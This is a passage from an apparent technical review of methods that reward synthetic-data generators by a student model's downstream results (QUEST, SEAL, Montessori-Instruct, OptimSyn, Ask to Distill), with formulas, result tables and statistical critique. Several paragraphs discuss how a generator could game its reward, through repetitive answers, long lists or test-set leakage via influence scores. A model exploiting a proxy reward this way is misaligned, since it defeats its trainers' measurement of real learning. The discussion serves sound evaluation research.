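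Using a predictor as a reward is riskier than using it to choose among finished datasets. Chen and Zhong used PAD only to choose among datasets and did not train a generator to lower it. The closest precedent for such training is Hosking and Riedel's discriminator reward. When they combined it with their other two rewards, human ratings fell.

A generator could exploit GRACE in the same way. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that a repetitive answer becomes easy to predict, so it would change the student's parameters very little and score well even if the student learned nothing from it. They say capable generators rarely produce such answers, but training a generator on the score would reward them.

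## Can a generator be trained on downstream results instead?

Researchers can also reward a generator based on how well a student model does on a test after training on the generated data, instead of using a proxy score. The generator then learns to write whatever improves the student's test result. This makes the reward match the goal, but only for the student and test used to compute it.

### Two loops, one inside the other

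The inner loop works like a small QA-based evaluation. The generator writes data, a student model trains on it or just reads it, which takes less compute, and the student's test result becomes the generator's reward.

The outer loop makes the generator more likely to produce data that received a high reward, then runs the inner loop again with the updated generator.

Training on downstream results takes far more compute than using a reward such as QAP, because a separate student must be trained and tested for every candidate, and the outer loop requires hundreds of candidates.

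The rewards are also noisy, because chance affects each student's result, and one result for a thousand generated questions doesn't show which of them helped. If five equally good candidates differ in their results only by chance, the best result will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the generator will learn to imitate that candidate even though it is no better than the others.

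### An exam for a simulated learner

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?*, avoided the training run by using a language model to simulate a learner. Their method, QUEST, uses college textbooks in five subjects and the exam questions at the end of each chapter. GPT-4o mini wrote one question for each section of a chapter and answered it from general knowledge. The same model then took the chapter's exam, instructed to use only these questions and answers as study material, and graded the exam.

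The utility of a question is

u = α(s_only − s_none) + (1 − α)(s_all − s_without)

Here s_none is the exam score with no study material, s_only is the score with only this question and its answer, s_all is the score with the chapter's whole set, and s_without is the score with the whole set without this question. The researchers set α to 0.5.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the learner scores 0.20 with nothing to study, 0.50 with one question, 0.70 with the whole set and 0.60 with the whole set except that question. The question's utility is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. If the set also contains a near-copy of the question, removing one of the two does not lower the score, and the utility falls only to 0.15. The formula therefore penalises repetition only slightly.

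A chapter with 16 questions requires 34 exams: 16 with a single question, 16 with one question left out, one with all the questions and one with none. Lee, Cho and colleagues did this for the first 20 chapters of each subject and fine-tuned the generator on questions with a utility of at least 0.1. They then tested the generator on five later chapters.

| Source of the questions | Microbiology | Chemistry | Economics | Sociology | US history | Average |
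|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No study material | 45.8 | 9.2 | 0.3 | 61.2 | 3.2 | 23.9 |
| Plain prompting | 62.3 | 39.7 | 40.3 | 60.7 | 19.4 | 44.5 |
| Prompting with written reasoning | 61.4 | 45.4 | 45.9 | 61.1 | 18.6 | 46.5 |
| Generator trained to imitate exam questions | 65.4 | 23.9 | 46.1 | 64.2 | 20.2 | 44.0 |
| QUEST | 75.6 | 45.7 | 58.2 | 64.9 | 31.1 | 55.1 |

The paper's headline improvement of 18.5% is relative to the best baseline's score of 46.5, and amounts to 8.6 exam points. The gain comes from three of the subjects. In chemistry, prompting with a few example exam questions had already reached 45.6. In sociology, the learner scored 61.2 without studying anything, so it evidently used prior knowledge despite its instructions, which left little for the questions to add.

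Generating questions that imitated exam questions worked slightly worse on average than plain prompting, even though the exam was used to measure the results. In chemistry, imitation lowered the score by almost 16 points. Similarity to human-written questions again predicted usefulness poorly.

The results vary by more than the paper's standard errors. For US history, plain prompting scored 19.4 in the main comparison, with a standard error of 0.1, and 23.3 in a later comparison that used the same models. QUEST's 31.1 is still well above both.

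### Utility and the usual measures of a good question

Lee, Cho and colleagues compared utility with several scores that take less computation. Salience is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how much a question matters for understanding the text. Expected information gain estimates how much the answer reduces a model's uncertainty. They also used ROUGE to compare each generated question with the most similar exam question.

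| Score | Correlation with utility |
|---|---|
| Salience | 0.097 |
| Expected information gain | −0.022 |
| ROUGE with the closest exam question | 0.040 |
| Similarity of meaning to the closest exam question | 0.250 |

Some of this weakness comes from noise in the utilities, which depend on only a few exam answers, and from the high salience of most questions. But training led to the same conclusion. Generators fine-tuned on questions with top salience or positive information gain improved on the measure used to choose the questions, but not on the exam. Selecting questions by utility gave the best exam score in every subject.

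The chemistry question "What are the 'Twelve Principles of Green Chemistry'?" had low salience but high utility, because it calls for a list that happened to help with the exam. A question about what happens to an atom's charge when it gains or loses electrons is more central to chemistry, and it had high salience but low utility. A generator might therefore raise its reward by asking for long lists, because the simulated learner has nothing else to study, though a student with the textbook open would gain less from them.

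Eight volunteers, all with a background in computer science, then read a section and three questions with answers, one chosen for high utility, one for high salience and one for high information gain. After attempting some exam problems, they rated how useful each question had been. The high-utility questions averaged 3.96 out of 5, compared with 2.97 for salience and 3.00 for information gain, and the correlation between utility and the ratings was 0.321.

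This supports utility as a measure of what people find useful for an exam they can see. It doesn't show that they learned more, because nobody graded their answers. The volunteers also judged questions picked for their scores and did not compare the trained generator with the untrained one.

### SEAL: a training run for every reward

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) kept the training run but made it very small. Their system, SEAL, uses the language model Qwen2.5-7B as both generator and student. The model reads a SQuAD passage and writes a list of its implications. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the list, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. The copy then answers the SQuAD questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy is the reward. The reward therefore measures whether the facts have entered the model's parameters,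 whereas an ordinary SQuAD student can look them up in the passage.

A model could in principle change much more than its training text, including the software around it. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that such a wide range of changes is hard to evaluate, and both studies let the model produce only training data and settings.

In each round of SEAL, the model wrote five lists for each of 50 passages, and the researchers trained on each list with three random seeds. These 750 training runs took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. The researchers kept the best list for each passage and fine-tuned the generator on those 50 lists. Some of the lists were probably selected by luck, because SQuAD has only about five questions per passage, so one answer changes a run's accuracy by about 20 points. The researchers had also tried GRPO and a similar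 algorithm, but found the training unstable.

The table shows accuracy after two rounds, on 974 questions about 200 new passages. In the last column, the student learned all 200 passages in one training run.

| Training text | One passage at a time | All 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
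| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and implications from SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

If two student models disagree on a quarter of the questions, the 95% margin for the difference between them is about ±3.1 points. The 7.3-point gain for single passages is well outside that margin, but the 2.8-point gain for 200 passages and SEAL's 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger model, are within it. The reward measured one passage at a time, which may be why less of the gain carried over to the 200-passage run.

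Zweiger and colleagues noticed that reinforcement learning had made the lists longer, and tested whether a different request could do the same job.

| What the prompt requests | Before reinforcement learning | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| A long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
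| Several rewritten versions of the passage | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 |

Adding the word "long" to the prompt, without any reinforcement learning, gave a better result than two rounds of reinforcement learning with the original prompt. So a small change to the prompt could have produced a large part of SEAL's headline gain. The downstream reward still helped with every prompt, and the question-and-answer format gained the most, 11.4 points. Even after that gain, it only came close to what rewriting the passage had achieved before any training.

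The reward also measured only what the test covered. When the researchers updated one model on a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. And SEAL needs human-written questions about every passage it trains on. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write those questions, but the reward would then depend on the quality of generated questions, which is the original problem.

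### Estimating the effect of one example

It takes less compute to calculate an influence score, which estimates how training on one example would change the student's loss. The loss is lower when the student gives more probability to the correct answers.

In *Montessori-Instruct*, Li, Yu and Xiong (2024) trained a student model for one step on a generated instruction and its response, and recorded how much the student's loss on a reference dataset fell. They then trained the generator to prefer instructions that had lowered the loss over ones that had raised it. After two rounds, a language-model judge preferred the responses of a student trained on the new generator's data to those of a student trained on the original generator's data in 60% of comparisons. A student trained on data from GPT-4o, a stronger generator, was preferred in 56%.

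The effect can also be calculated from gradients, without taking the step. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) gives the direction in which the loss on an example z rises fastest. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, one step on the generated example z changes the loss on a validation example z′ by approximately

−η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

Suppose a student has two parameters, a learning rate of 0.1 and a validation gradient of (2, 1). Training on a generated example with gradient (1, 1) changes the validation loss by −0.1 × (2 + 1) = −0.3, so the example helps. Training on one with gradient (−1, 1) changes the loss by −0.1 × (−2 + 1) = +0.1, so that example does harm.

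Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPTIMSYN*, adapted this estimate to Adam, the method that usually trains language models:

influence = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ))

Γ is the update that Adam would make for the generated example, θᵢ are the student's parameters after pass i through the data, and ηᵢ is the average learning rate in that pass. The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite, whatever the size of the update.

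In OptimSyn, one language model reads a document and writes criteria for a good question and answer about it. A much larger, fixed model then writes a question-answer pair to meet those criteria. If the pair passes basic format and safety checks, the first model's reward is the pair's influence on the student. Scoring about 20,000 pairs and training on the rewards took ten hours on eight processors, far less time than 20,000 separate training runs would take.

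Influence measured this way is still an estimate. It assumes a small training step from a student that has had only a brief warm-up, and it considers each pair alone, so it doesn't penalise near-copies. When Fan and colleagues trained students on random subsets of the generated data, the subsets' influence explained a little over half of the variance in accuracy, and the benefit flattened out where influence was highest.

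They also tried three quality scores as rewards in place of influence. The averages below are calculated from their results on six medical tests.

| Reward | Average of six tests | Average without MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| Similarity to educational web text | 47.8 | 46.0 |
| A language model's quality comparisons | 48.5 | 47.1 |
| Ratings of professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness | 50.1 | 49.7 |
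| Influence | 53.4 | 52.3 |

The best student, trained on pairs generated with influence as the reward, improved by 8.1 points. Students also improved, by up to 4.8 points, when the quality scores were the reward. Like the QRelScore experiment, this comparison did not include a student trained on pairs generated without any reward.

### When the test supplies the reward

The table has a separate column that excludes MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, because the reward was based on it. Fan and colleagues calculated influence using MedQA's official test split of 1,273 questions as the validation set, and they also reported the student's result on MedQA.

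The reward favoured pairs that would lower the student's loss on those questions and answers. The researchers argue that the evaluation is still fair because the student never trained on them. But the questions influenced which training pairs were chosen, and software that looks for copied text wouldn't detect this because the information passes through the gradients. The MedQA result therefore can't show how well the student would do on new questions of the same kind.

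On the other five tests, which are better evidence, influence still leads the best quality score by 2.7 points, so fitting to MedQA doesn't explain the whole advantage.

A good influence score also needs plenty of validation questions. When the score was based on 100 random MedQA questions, the student averaged 46.7 on the six tests, less than with any of the three quality scores. With 800 questions it averaged 53.3, about the same as with the full set. Choosing 100 questions to cover a wide range of skills raised the average to 50.5. A researcher with few real questions may therefore do better with a quality score than with a poorly estimated influence score.

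### Rewarding questions that have no answers

In *Ask to Distill*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained question generators for a teaching method that needs questions but no correct answers. The student model writes a response to a question, and a stronger teacher model shows which tokens it considers likely at each step. The student then shifts its own probabilities towards the teacher's. A question is valuable if the student's response reaches points where the teacher's guidance would change those probabilities.

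The researchers did not train a student for each question. They scored each position t of the response with

sₜ = min(δₜ / δ_ref, 1) × ωₜ

where δₜ measures how much teacher and student disagree about the next token, δ_ref is a fixed reference level, and ωₜ is the probability that the teacher gives to the student's 16 most likely tokens. If the disagreement is half the reference level and ωₜ is 0.8, the score is 0.4. The reward adds up the scores and divides by the square root of the response's length, then applies discounts for long responses and for questions that resemble others in the batch.

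At a constant score per token, this reward keeps rising with length, even after the discount. A hundred tokens scoring 0.4 each earn 40 / 10 = 4, while 400 earn 160 / 20 = 8, less a discount of under 2%. The generator could have exploited this by asking questions that need long answers, but it evidently didn't, since responses to its questions were 20% shorter than responses to real ones.

Sun and colleagues compared questions from the trained generator with questions from the untrained one, a comparison missing from the OptimSyn table. For three pairs of student and teacher, the trained generator's questions led to average scores on six mathematics tests that were 3.4 to 5.1 points higher. The researchers had used one of these tests, AMC23, to choose which version of each student to keep, and they warn that its results are not held out. Without AMC23, the gains are 3.0 to 4.0 points. The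 lead over real questions is less secure, at 0.3 to 3.6 points.

They also used real questions to check whether the score predicts learning. They updated a student on one question at a time and measured how much closer it came to the teacher on other questions. Across 1,500 questions, this improvement had a correlation of 0.750 with the score, or 0.399 after controlling for response length and the student's success rate and uncertainty. Accuracy followed the score less closely. When questions were divided into five sets by score, the lowest-scoring set gave a student 41.1% accuracy, compared with 43.5% for the second highest and 43.1% for the highest. The difference between the top two sets is small enough to be chance, but these results don't suggest that raising the score beyond its usual range would keep helping.

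Repeating the process with the improved student added almost nothing. On three programming tests, the first round raised average accuracy from 29.0% to 40.5%, and two more rounds raised it only to 41.0%.

### Testing on what the reward did not use

A downstream result becomes a proxy when it is used as a reward, because it covers only one student model and one test. Even if the generator doesn't exploit the reward, picking the best of several results favours those that were high partly by chance, and that part of the gain will not carry over to a new test.

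QUEST and SEAL guard against this by testing on chapters and passages that were not used in training. OptimSyn could have calculated influence on MedQA's separate development questions and kept the test questions for the final evaluation. A harder check would be to give students taught with QUEST's questions a different kind of exam on the same material, written by another teacher. Their gain should persist if the generator learned what matters in a chapter, and vanish if it only learned what this textbook's authors like to ask.

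The reward also depends on the student model, so another test would be to change the student. Fan and colleagues used criteria learned for one eight-billion-parameter model to train larger, smaller and unrelated models, which mostly improved over their untrained versions. This is encouraging, though a comparison with criteria learned without the influence reward would be more informative. For QUEST, the evidence is mixed. When Lee, Cho and colleagues gave the plain-prompting questions and answers to GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini, the microbiology score rose from 62.0 to 71.0 and the chemistry score fell from 41.4 to 17.3. They did not test GPT-4o with the trained generator's questions, so that generator's advantage could depend on the student that supplied its rewards.

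The direct test for human learners would be to randomly assign students to study a chapter with questions from either the trained or the untrained generator, then compare their exam scores. If exam scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a gain of 8.6 points, the size of QUEST's, with 80% probability would take about 85 students in each group. The true gain could well be smaller, since students usually have the textbook as well as the questions, and detecting a gain of 4 points would take nearly 400 in each group.
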